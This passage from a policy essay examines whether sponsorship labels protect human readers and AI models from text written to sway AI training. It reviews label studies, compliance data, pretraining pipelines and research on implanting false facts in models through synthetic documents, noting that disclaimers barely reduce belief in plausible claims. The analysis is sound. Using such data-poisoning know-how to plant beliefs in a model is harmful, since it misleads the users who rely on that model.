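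The safe harbour is the weakest option. It would protect Cowen, who writes under his own name, but not Gwern, who uses a pseudonym. Anonymous writers would have to identify themselves to avoid the label, the choice the Court objected to in *McIntyre*. Extending the safe harbour to unsigned personal writing would solve this problem and also exempt the Wikipedia volunteers, but the rule would then be very similar in practice to a payment rule.

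European human-rights law gives legislators more room to regulate speech than the First Amendment does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, but permits restrictions that the law sets out clearly, that serve a listed aim such as protecting other people's rights, and that are necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights weighs these aims against the burden on speech, and gives governments more discretion over commercial speech than over political debate. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld by nine votes to eight a British ban that kept an animal-rights group's political advertisement off television. American courts would almost certainly have struck down such a ban. But in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), the European Court ruled for a newspaper that had been ordered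 to identify anonymous commenters, because the Austrian courts had not properly weighed the value of anonymity. A compulsory label naming a paying sponsor would probably survive this balancing. A duty on unpaid writers to declare that they hope to influence AI would be much harder to justify, and would still have to be clear enough for them to know when it applied.

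## Do sponsorship labels work on human readers?

A short statement that names a paying sponsor is the label most likely to be upheld in court, but that doesn't make it useful. It works only if the people required to provide it do so, and if readers notice it, recognize the text as an advertisement, and judge the text differently as a result. Researchers have studied all four conditions, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

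Almost all this research concerns people who read a page themselves. It applies directly to text written to influence AI training only if people also visit the page, as they might with a hotel review on a blog. But the proposed rule is modeled on advertising labels, so how well those labels have worked gives some idea of what the rule could achieve.

### Noticing a label and recognising an advertisement

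Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested how a label's wording and position affect whether readers recognise advertising. In one of two experiments described in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 242 people saw an ordinary news story and a paid article that quoted an executive of an invented company. The paid article had 12 versions, combining four label wordings with three positions on the page. Only 17 people, or 7 percent, identified it as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to do so if the label used a clear term such as "advertising" than if it said "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is very imprecise because it rests on 17 correct answers spread over 12 versions, but later studies also favour plain wording.

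The other experiment used eye tracking. Forty percent of people looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90 percent when it was in the middle and 60 percent when it was at the bottom. Only 17 percent of readers recognised the article as advertising. If the groups were about the same size, nearly two-thirds of readers looked at the label, so most of those who saw it did not recognise the article as advertising.

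The FTC recommends a label at the top, and the draft FARA rule would make that the default position. These results complicate that advice, because readers often skip straight to the story. The 60 percent figure for the bottom of the page offers little reassurance about the Hanover Institute's label, which comes below even the site's menus.

A larger experiment produced similar results with a national sample. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) surveyed 800 US adults through the polling company YouGov. Most of them read a 515-word article about mobile banking, sponsored by Bank of America, on a page that looked like Vox, The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. The researchers varied the label's wording and prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. Overall, 9 percent of these readers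 recognised the article as advertising.

| Feature of the label | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
| Bank's logo beside the label | 10.5% |

Better design roughly doubled or tripled recognition, although the difference for the logo was only marginally significant. Even with the clearest wording, seven out of eight readers did not recognize the article as advertising. About 60 other participants saw the same article with a reporter's byline and an ordinary banner advertisement. Two of them thought the whole article was advertising, about the same rate as among people who saw the words "partner content". The numbers are small, but they suggest that "partner content", the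 vaguest label, had almost no effect on recognition.

The 9 percent figure may be too low, because the question was hard. Participants first did an unrelated task, then had to say whether the page had contained any advertising and explain where. Some may have thought that "advertising" meant banners. Many had also forgotten basic facts about the page, such as which news organisation had published it.

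Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky asked a more direct question and got a more encouraging answer, as Sahni and Nair (2016) describe in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*. Of 598 internet users who saw a paid article labelled "sponsored content", 27 percent thought a reporter or editor had written it. The labelled article still misled many people, but far fewer than nine in ten. Recognition probably depends on how hard readers are thinking about the source, and someone casually looking for a hotel may not think about it at all.

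The FTC reached a more hopeful conclusion from a much smaller sample. Its staff report *Blurred Lines*, published in December 2017, summarises research it began after a workshop on native advertising, according to DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Research Indicates Disclosures Help Consumers Recognize Ads* describes the design. Researchers interviewed 48 people and tracked their eye movements as they used eight sets of web pages, four from search engines and four from media sites. Each person saw either the original advertisements or versions with labels that followed earlier FTC guidance. The FTC concluded that changes to wording, position, text size and colour could "greatly increase" the likelihood that people recognise the advertisements.

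That is good evidence that many labels in use at the time were worse than they needed to be. But with 48 people divided between two versions, it can't reliably show how often a good label works. Large gains are also easy from a low starting point, as the banking article showed. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and likewise found that few people noticed disclosures, but those who did tended to recognise an attempt to persuade them.

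### What readers do with the information

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) provides the most comprehensive evidence on how labels affect judgement. It combines 57 data sets with 278,791 participants in total, covering product placement on television, sponsored blogs and similar content. Each study compared people who received a disclosure with people who did not.

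The researchers expressed every effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The table also gives these figures in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This conversion assumes that the two groups were the same size.

| What the disclosure affected | Average correlation | Approximate change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | +0.53 |
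| Understanding that it was meant to persuade | 0.257 | +0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | +0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or take similar action | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Disclosures had a moderate effect on what people understood and slightly lowered their opinion of the brand, by 0.22 standard deviations. At that size, about 59 percent of people who saw no disclosure would like the brand more than the average person who saw one. Disclosures had no clear effect on whether people intended to buy the product. A hotel chain that had to label its blogger's praise would lose some credibility, but on this evidence it might not lose many bookings.

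Eisend and colleagues also tested how disclosures produce these effects. People who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better, but recognition alone did not make them like it less. Their attitude changed when they understood that someone was trying to persuade them. Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade had more than twice the effect on this understanding (a correlation of 0.449, against 0.203 for others), although the higher figure comes from only six results. But legislators would find a label that states the writer's purpose harder to defend under the First Amendment than one that names the payer.

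Timing also made a large difference. When the disclosure came after the content, its correlation with brand attitude was −0.348, compared with −0.048 for disclosures at other times. People may resent discovering that an apparently independent story was an advertisement, or may still have the disclosure fresh in mind when they answer the questions. Many visitors leave a web page before reaching the end, so they would miss a disclosure placed there. Disclosures helped children and adolescents recognise advertising much less than they helped adults.

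Publishers have a reason to prefer labels that readers miss. In the banking experiment, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility 3.93 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Amazeen and Wojdynski didn't randomly assign recognition, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of reader who spots advertisements. They also cite evidence from Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognise paid material too easily. Publishers will have the same incentive under any rule that lets them choose a label's wording and design.

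### A field experiment on a restaurant app

Most of the studies above showed people an advertisement and then asked them questions. Sahni and Nair instead observed what 265,975 users of Zomato, a restaurant-search app, did over about six weeks in 2014. They randomly divided the users into six groups. One group saw no advertisements. Another saw paid listings with no label, which looked exactly like the unpaid results. Two groups saw ordinary labels that read "Ad" or "Sponsored", and two saw the same labels with a bright highlight around the listing.

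The highlighted listings were meant to show how people behave when they aren't deceived. The ordinary labels were probably adequate if people who saw them behaved like people who saw highlighted labels, and probably failing if they behaved like people who saw no labels.

Paid listings raised visits to a restaurant's page by about 41 percent and calls by about 68 percent. The labels didn't reduce this benefit. Among users who saw unlabelled advertisements, the chance of calling the advertised restaurant was 0.031 percent, almost the same as with no advertisement. It was 0.068 percent with the "Ad" label, 0.052 percent with "Sponsored", and 0.047 and 0.058 percent with the highlighted versions. Sahni and Nair found no significant difference between ordinary and highlighted labels, and concluded that the ordinary ones were not deceiving people.

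They also found that most of the extra calls came from people who saw the advertisement, continued searching and later clicked on the restaurant's unpaid listing. They interpreted this to mean that users treated the advertisement as useful information and found a restaurant more attractive because it was willing to pay for one. In this market, labelling would not hurt a company.

The study is unusually well designed because it randomises the label and measures behaviour. But calls were rare, probably no more than a few dozen in each group of about 44,000 users, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between ordinary and highlighted labels. Visits to restaurant pages were more common, and the label had no detectable effect on them, even compared with no label.

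In an article for Stanford's business school, Waikar (2018) says the result shows that people are very good at telling native advertisements from other content. The experiment didn't measure that directly, because nobody asked the users what they recognised. A person can notice a label and still call the restaurant.

The setting also differs from that of paid articles. For someone searching for a restaurant, a paid listing is one more option they can check. A paid article that poses as an independent review gives the reader a false reason to trust the recommendation. Sahni and Nair caution that people may respond differently to advertisements made to look like news. Their result is therefore much more reassuring about labelled search results than about the hotel chain's blogger.

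### Disclosure can make the advice worse

Experiments on labels usually keep the text the same and change only the disclosure. In practice, a writer who has to disclose a payment may write something different.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. People who learned of the conflict still gave the advice too much weight, and advisers who disclosed it could become more biased. Some felt morally free to exaggerate once they had warned their clients. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they could expect clients to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms further.

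Disclosure leaves the client worse off if it leads the adviser to add more exaggeration than the client discounts. Suppose a blogger thinks a hotel deserves 6 out of 10 but gives it 7 because of an undisclosed fee. If the blogger discloses the fee and raises the score to 9, and readers subtract only one point, they end up with 8, which is further from the truth than the 7 they would have accepted without the label.

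It is unclear how often disclosure does harm in practice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have had mixed results, and that in some, feedback, sanctions and social norms seemed to reduce the harm. But they think the experiments with favourable results are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who informed clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had a reason to promote a particular jar, but also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy argue that compulsory disclosure can worsen the conflict and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

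Reputation would probably restrain a travel blogger with regular readers, but it would do little to restrain a contractor who posts under dozens of invented names. When text is written for AI training, the developer may also remove the label but keep the exaggeration.

### Labels that name an AI author

Some legislators want labels to say whether a machine wrote a text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

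The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose by almost the same amount as that of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have removed as much as a fifth of the effect, but probably not more. The label also had no significant effect on whether people thought the message was accurate or whether they intended to share it.

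Compared with the human label, the AI label did reduce persuasion among older participants. The researchers chose topics that few people have firm opinions about, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. A label might matter more for an emotional story that readers take for somebody's real experience.

Other research has found that people do rate AI-written text lower. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, particularly if the alternative was a human expert. In another, an AI label made the source seem less competent but didn't change people's opinion of the advice or their willingness to use it. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) concludes from more recent research that AI labels lower the perceived credibility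 of news and political content, whatever its quality.

These findings are compatible because people can rate a source lower and still change their minds by the same amount. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of political messages poorly predict how persuasive the messages are. Legislators who want to reduce manipulation should give more weight to measurements of attitudes than to ratings.

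Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the experiment, recommends that governments consider additional measures, such as media education. But the result doesn't justify abandoning sponsorship labels. A "Written by AI" label gives readers no information about anyone's motive. Eisend and colleagues found that people changed their attitude to a brand when they understood the attempt to persuade them. Anyone reading the Hanover Institute's reports has much more reason to care that Israel's government paid for them than that a chatbot probably wrote them.

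A general AI label can also mislead readers. According to Helberger and colleagues, people who see "AI-generated" often assume a machine wrote the entire text, even if a person wrote it and used AI only for editing. Since a hotel either paid the blogger or didn't, a payment label is less likely to cause this confusion.

### How many paid posts carry a label?

Even a well-designed label can't inform readers if writers leave it off. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025), the largest study of compliance, estimates that 96 percent of sponsored posts on Twitter had no disclosure. The researchers collected more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 large brands. Of these, 773,393 carried a label such as "#ad". The researchers had no contracts or payment records for the rest, so they inferred payment from the wording.

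The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, using labelled posts as examples of paid content. As examples of unpaid content, they used unlabelled posts that contained at least one common conversational phrase, such as "last night", and none of the phrases most typical of labelled advertisements, such as "use code". They then removed all these phrases from the posts so that the classifier would have to learn from the other words.

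In a test on examples it hadn't seen, the classifier flagged 89.2 percent of the labelled advertisements and wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of the conversational posts. It went on to flag 24 percent of the remaining 97 million unlabelled posts. Some of those would be false alarms, so the researchers corrected the figure. If *s* is the true share of paid posts, then

0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*) = 0.24,

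which makes *s* just under 20 percent. That amounts to about 19 million undisclosed paid posts, about 25 times the number with a label.

The estimate is reliable only if labelled and unlabelled paid posts use similar language and the conversational examples resemble unpaid posts in general. Nobody can check either assumption with these data. The second is doubtful, because an enthusiastic customer who repeats a shop's sale announcement without payment also sounds like an advertisement. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that their conversational examples may be unusually informal, which would inflate the estimate.

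They therefore ran a conservative version that used randomly selected unlabelled posts as the examples of unpaid content. Some of these posts were presumably hidden advertisements, which made the classifier less likely to flag similar ones. The undisclosed share fell to 82 percent. A separate version that used ChatGPT to sort the examples gave 97 percent.

The exact figure is uncertain, but only a very large error would overturn the main finding. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent of unpaid posts instead of 8.2 percent, the true share of paid posts among those 97 million would be only about 6 percent. Even then, 88 percent of all paid posts would be undisclosed, because labelled posts are so rare.

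Nondisclosure also appears to be common where the evidence of payment is more direct. Affiliate links pay the person who posts them a commission on sales, so researchers don't have to guess at the financial connection. Ershov and colleagues cite a study by Mathur and others that found no disclosure on 93 percent of affiliate content on YouTube and 95 percent on Pinterest in March 2018.

The European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers for a review published in 2024 and found that only 20 percent systematically disclosed their advertising. An influencer who labelled half of their paid posts would not count as disclosing systematically, so that figure doesn't show what share of paid posts lacked a label. Smaller checks in France, Spain, the United Kingdom and Ireland found non-disclosure rates between 50 and 80 percent.

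### Have stricter rules helped?

US regulators gave influencers increasingly explicit instructions during the years that Ershov and colleagues studied. The FTC issued guidance in 2015, sent letters to 90 prominent influencers and marketers in 2017, and told influencers in 2019 to put the disclosure at the beginning of a post. Over those years, the share of the average brand's sponsored posts that were undisclosed fell from 98.4 percent to 94.4 percent. The study had no comparison group, so its results don't establish that the guidance caused even this small improvement.

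The 2019 change allows a more specific test because researchers can see where a hashtag appears in a post. Only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved their disclosures towards the beginning of posts. The share of paid posts that these nine, which included Disney, Best Buy and Foot Locker, left undisclosed also fell by about 39 percentage points relative to other brands. Some companies evidently respond to guidance, but the nine tended to be older firms in traditional industries.

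Weak enforcement probably explains much of the rest. Ershov and colleagues report that the FTC had never fined an influencer and that most of the brands it caught settled without paying. The exception, the tea and skincare company Teami, paid $1 million. A celebrity can charge around $250,000 for a single post.

Stricter rules may increase disclosure. In Germany, where Ershov and his colleagues describe the regulations as stringent, they found that between 40 and 60 percent of Instagram influencers' sponsored posts were undisclosed. That share is much lower than the American figure for Twitter, but the platforms, samples and methods differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the law alone.

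These numbers are a warning for any rule on text written to influence AI training. The influencers in these studies posted publicly, often under their own names, for brands anyone could identify. An earlier version of the Twitter paper, *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2023), found that undisclosed posts tended to come from smaller accounts, which regulators are less likely to notice. A GEO agency that spreads a client's message across hundreds of minor blogs would be even harder to monitor.

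### What does a missing label mean?

Low compliance is a particular problem if honest writers label their paid work and dishonest ones don't, because the labels then identify the writers readers had least reason to worry about. Readers may also trust unlabeled work too much, since someone who knows that the law requires a label might assume that nobody paid for work without one.

The Twitter estimates show how wrong that conclusion could be. According to the main classification, about 19.4 percent of all posts in the study were paid, compared with 18.8 percent of posts without a label. The absence of a label was therefore almost no evidence that a post was independent, and readers could not easily have identified the paid posts by reading more carefully. When Ershov and colleagues removed the hashtags from labelled advertisements and showed the posts to Twitter users, 34 percent failed to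 identify them as sponsored.

How much harm this does depends on what readers believe about compliance. If they know that most advertisers ignore the rule, a missing label won't reassure them. The sponsorship experiments described above mainly compare a labelled text with the same text unlabelled. To measure false reassurance, researchers would need to test whether people trust unlabelled pages more once they are used to seeing labels on others. The AI-authorship experiment offers a small hint. Among people who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most of them didn't assume a human author, but they had no reason to expect a label, and their assumptions might change if the law required one.

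The selection problem also penalises compliance, because a labelled article loses some of the credibility that a competitor's concealed advertisement keeps. Similarly, registration helped journalists expose Israel's contractors, but the Pravda network's readers get no comparable notice. A rule that only conscientious sponsors obey could direct most public suspicion at them and leave the worst material looking ordinary.

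A duty to disclose makes it an offence to conceal a payment, even when the content is accurate. Without that duty, a government contractor or advocacy group that secretly commissions accurate essays may have broken no law. A regulator enforcing the duty doesn't have to prove that any sentence is false, and an invoice or a contract may be enough evidence. Besides getting honest writers to label their work, the rule gives a former employee something to report and a client a reason to refuse an agency's offer of undisclosed posts.

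This argument is sound, but it relies on enforcement. Most of the undisclosed Twitter posts appeared while the FTC already expected a label, so legal liability alone was clearly not enough. A company has a financial reason to conceal a payment whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If hiding a payment is worth $1,000 and the fine is $53,088, the US maximum for a fake review, the regulator needs to catch about one violation in 50 to remove the incentive. Ordinary undisclosed endorsements normally carry no civil penalty for a first offense, so even certain detection might not deter them.

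Undisclosed sponsorship would be especially hard to detect on pages aimed at crawlers. The FTC learns of undisclosed advertising mainly through consumer complaints, and a page with almost no human visitors will produce very few. Investigators would have to rely more on business records. This would make agencies easier to pursue, because their files may connect hundreds of unlabelled pages to the clients who paid for them.

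## What does a label do once a model reads it?

A label on the blogger's paid post for the hotel chain can affect a model in training only if it survives several stages of processing. A chatbot that retrieves the page while answering skips most of these stages but may still leave the disclosure out of its answer.

### Following one label through the pipeline

Suppose the post is 600 words long and the disclosure is "Paid for by" followed by the hotel chain's name. The blogger could put it in a banner image, in the page's metadata (information in the code that visitors don't see), in the footer, or in the first sentence of the article.

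First, a program called an extractor pulls the text from the page. It drops the banner image, along with the metadata unless the developer saves it separately. It may also remove the footer as boilerplate. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) explains that one extractor, jusText, divides a page into blocks and sorts them by length, density of links and frequency of very common words such as "the". A short disclosure in its own block looks like boilerplate on at least two of these measures.

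*WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, found that Resiliparse kept 22.8 percent of the boilerplate snippets it should have removed, Trafilatura 6.6 percent and Goose3 2.4 percent. If a footer disclosure is typical boilerplate, it survives between one time in 40 and one time in four, depending on the extractor. Text in the body of the page survives much more often, but Resiliparse still dropped about a quarter of the snippets it should have kept.

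Developers have little reason to notice when extraction removes disclosures. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on text from the extractors jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse scored within one point of each other on standard tests, which don't measure whether disclosures survived.

Developers then filter and deduplicate the text. Olmo 3's developers cut recurring passages of 500 bytes or more, so a short disclosure should survive unless it is part of a longer standard footer. Near-identical copies of the whole article are a bigger problem. If a travel site reposts the article without its first sentence, which contains the label, a deduplication program may keep either version. With one labelled original and nine unlabelled copies, a program that chose at random would keep the label one time in ten.

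Some developers also rewrite training text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's report on its language model, describes rephrasing part of the corpus and turning some of it into questions and answers. If the post were turned into a question and answer about the hotel's breakfast, the result would probably omit the sponsor.

The developer then packs the surviving documents into sequences of fixed length, often cutting a document where one sequence ends and the next begins. The post is about 800 tokens long, so with sequences of 4,096 tokens, a cut would separate the disclosure from some of the praise about one time in five. Long reports like the Hanover Institute's would nearly always be cut. Developers can reduce this problem by starting every sequence with a new document.

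A disclosure's position also matters during training. A model predicts each token only from those before it, so a disclosure at the end of a page cannot affect how the model processes the praise above it. The model can learn that such praise tends to precede a disclosure, but that is less useful than a warning at the beginning.

| Position of the disclosure | After extraction | After deduplication | During training |
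|---|---|---|---|
| Banner image | Gone | – | – |
| Page metadata | Gone, unless the developer saves it | Depends on which copy remains | Absent, unless the developer adds it back |
| Footer | Usually gone | Depends on which copy remains | Too late to affect the text above it |
| First sentence | Usually present | Depends on which copy remains | Precedes the praise, unless a cut separates them |

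### What a developer could do with it

A developer who finds the label can drop the page. StepFun's crawler already uses a model to remove pages that seem written for search engines, and a reliable label would be easier to detect than a style of writing. But dropping labelled pages would penalise honest sponsors and give an agency that wanted its clients' text in training data a strong reason to leave the label off.

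Source tags let developers keep a text and still treat it differently. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version called conditional training on a tiny model with 124 million parameters. They used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity (insults, threats and so on) and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned which kinds of sentence follow each marker, so the researchers supplied the "good" marker when they generated text. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. For a given reduction in toxicity, conditional training also preserved the model's general abilities better than filtering did.

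Tags can also affect how much a model learns from different sources. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest were junk, biographies of so many other people that the model rarely saw any of them twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Without being told what the token meant, the model evidently learned that text after it was worth storing.

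The researchers recommend putting domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of web text for this reason. In a footnote they add that tagging the junk also works, but they consider it impractical because junk comes from many websites and has no common marker. A standard sponsorship label would provide one. However, their junk was useless to learn because it almost never recurred. An advertiser who wants to influence a model repeats the message, so the model might well learn it even with a label.

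In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested domain names as labels on real web text. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with a line giving its domain name. The last 10 percent left these lines out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a model trained without domain names on 240 billion tokens.

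Putting a domain name in the prompt also changed the model's behaviour after training. The model answered 60.9 percent of common-sense test questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Replacing the domain names with random codes worked too, which suggests that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

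Later research has tested which kinds of tag help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training but tags for quality, topic or format did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores also help if they are fine-grained, while coarse tags made no noticeable difference. With either web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to show that training with metadata can also make models worse on short prompts, which give them little context for inferring what kind of text they are reading.

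Given these findings, a developer probably wouldn't adopt a simple "sponsored" or "not sponsored" tag to save computing power, because it is about as coarse as a tag can be. A tag that names the sponsor is more specific and might be more useful. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of questions whose answers depend on the reader's country, found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping web addresses in news text, and recommends that developers stop discarding them.

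At least one production model already learns from source tags. StepFun put a readable line before each training example giving the example's type (such as book or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict these lines along with the text. After that, the lines stayed in the input, but the model was no longer trained to predict them. Adding a field for the sponsor would be technically easy if the developer knew who the sponsor was.

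The problem of documents being cut up also has a partial solution, which is to repeat the label throughout the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe text, with the tokens making up 5 percent of its length, so that most fragments of a reasonable length would include one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested the same token, among other measures, at different points in pretraining. A developer could mark paid text in the same way, but people would not want to read a page that repeated its disclosure every few words.

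All of this work measures a model's abilities, its knowledge or the tone of its output, and none of it shows that a tag stops a model from accepting what the tagged text claims.

### Could a model learn the lesson unaided?

A developer might do nothing with the label and hope the model learns that sponsored text is less reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that something like this can happen.

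Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions, which stated whom each alias referred to, and on questions and answers giving facts about the person behind each alias. Every definition began with one of two random strings, one used only when the definition agreed with the answers and the other only when it didn't. In a mismatched case, an alias might be defined as Socrates while all the answers about it described someone else.

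In a second stage, the model was trained on new definitions, all correct, with the same two strings but no questions. When then tested on the new aliases, it did better on those whose definitions carried the string that had been reliable before. Ordinary training alone had taught it to learn more from one source than from another.

The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It weakened when the strings predicted accuracy less consistently. On a direct test of who each alias stood for, the effect vanished when the string came at the end of the definition, which is another reason to doubt that disclosures in footers work. On the same test, the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

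A sponsorship label would work like this only if labelled text were a worse guide than other text to what the model reads elsewhere, and it may not be. If most reviews of a hotel are favourable, a favourable paid review agrees with them, so training gives the model no reason to discount it. If mostly careful companies comply with labelling rules, the model might even learn that "Paid for by" is a sign of reliability.

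Models seem to acquire attitudes towards sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models prefer some news outlets and shops to others, and that the number of documents mentioning an outlet together with "journalistic standards" doesn't explain how models rank the outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read images as well as text have learned to associate news brands with different degrees of credibility. Both papers concern how a trained model treats a source it is shown, not how much it learned from that source in training.

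### Text that is marked as false

The most relevant training experiments used a blunter label, which told the model that the text was false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how to implant false facts in a model and whether the model then "believes" them, meaning that it uses them in related tasks and defends them when challenged. The study mainly used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 24 false facts. Some contradicted basic science, such as a law of gravity based on the cube of distance. Others were conceivable, such as a claim that a golfer rejected an offer he had in fact accepted.

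For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. These came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per fact. The team then fine-tuned Llama on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Afterwards the model usually behaved as if the fact were true. For instance, after training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F, it used that temperature when writing software for an oven. Most of the beliefs survived four rounds of argument with another model, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile.

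The team then repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also said which claims were false. Both reduced belief in the most absurd facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Making the short disclaimer more conspicuous, by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either.

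The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed it a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and identified the text as false. Either the model did not use this ability during training, or it identified the falsehood and learned the claim anyway. In a separate test, the documents' apparent credibility had little effect on belief, which was about as strong when they cited famous institutions as when they cited invented ones or none at all.

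One kind of framing did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. They included an instruction that the facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer believed the facts. In documents, the same framing weakened belief substantially but did not always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that pretending gives the model a separate role for storing the false information, so its ordinary answers don't change.

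| What the model was told in training | Effect on belief in absurd claims | Effect on belief in plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| The document is false | Reduced | Little or none |
| The document is false, and these parts are wrong | Reduced | Little or none |
| Pretend the claims are true (documents) | Prevented | Weakened on the hardest test |
| Pretend the claims are true (conversations) | Prevented | Prevented |

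Even in the main experiment, every synthetic document began with a short tag that the web pages lacked. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, but the model still treated the fact as true when asked about it with no tag in the prompt. A tag can therefore limit when a model mentions a fact without preventing the model from learning it.

Slocum and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn less from unreliable sources, but a difference in training may explain it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model first saw many examples in which the tag predicted whether a statement would agree with other text. Slocum and colleagues used disclaimers without this earlier training. If so, even a clear warning changes what a model absorbs only after the model has learned that such warnings help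 predict other text.

A later experiment supports the idea that context can limit what a model learns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each placed after a block of text that already stated the fact. The trained model believed the fact more strongly than the original model did when it only read the fact in a prompt. But it gave up the belief when a user argued back, unlike a model trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 documents. The smaller number of documents may partly explain this.

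Researchers who write synthetic documents usually leave out disclaimers. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), for example, the writing model's instructions include "Do NOT include any disclaimers" and a ban on mentioning that the document is synthetic. If Slocum and colleagues are right, these omissions help little when the claims are plausible.

### The missing experiment on sponsorship

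No published experiment appears to have tested sponsorship labels in pretraining. The results on false text suggest that such labels would have little effect. "Paid for by the hotel chain" is a much weaker warning than "this is false", and praise for a hotel is very plausible. But the comparison isn't exact, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on thousands of documents about a single fact, all with the same warning. During pretraining, a model would see sponsorship labels on text about many subjects, along with independent text about the same subjects, so it would have far more opportunity to learn what the labels mean.

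A direct test would start with several hundred pairs of invented brands, so that no model could know them already. The researchers would add reviews favouring one brand in each pair to an ordinary corpus and train several versions of the same model:

| Version | Reviews in the corpus | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shows the model's preferences without any reviews |
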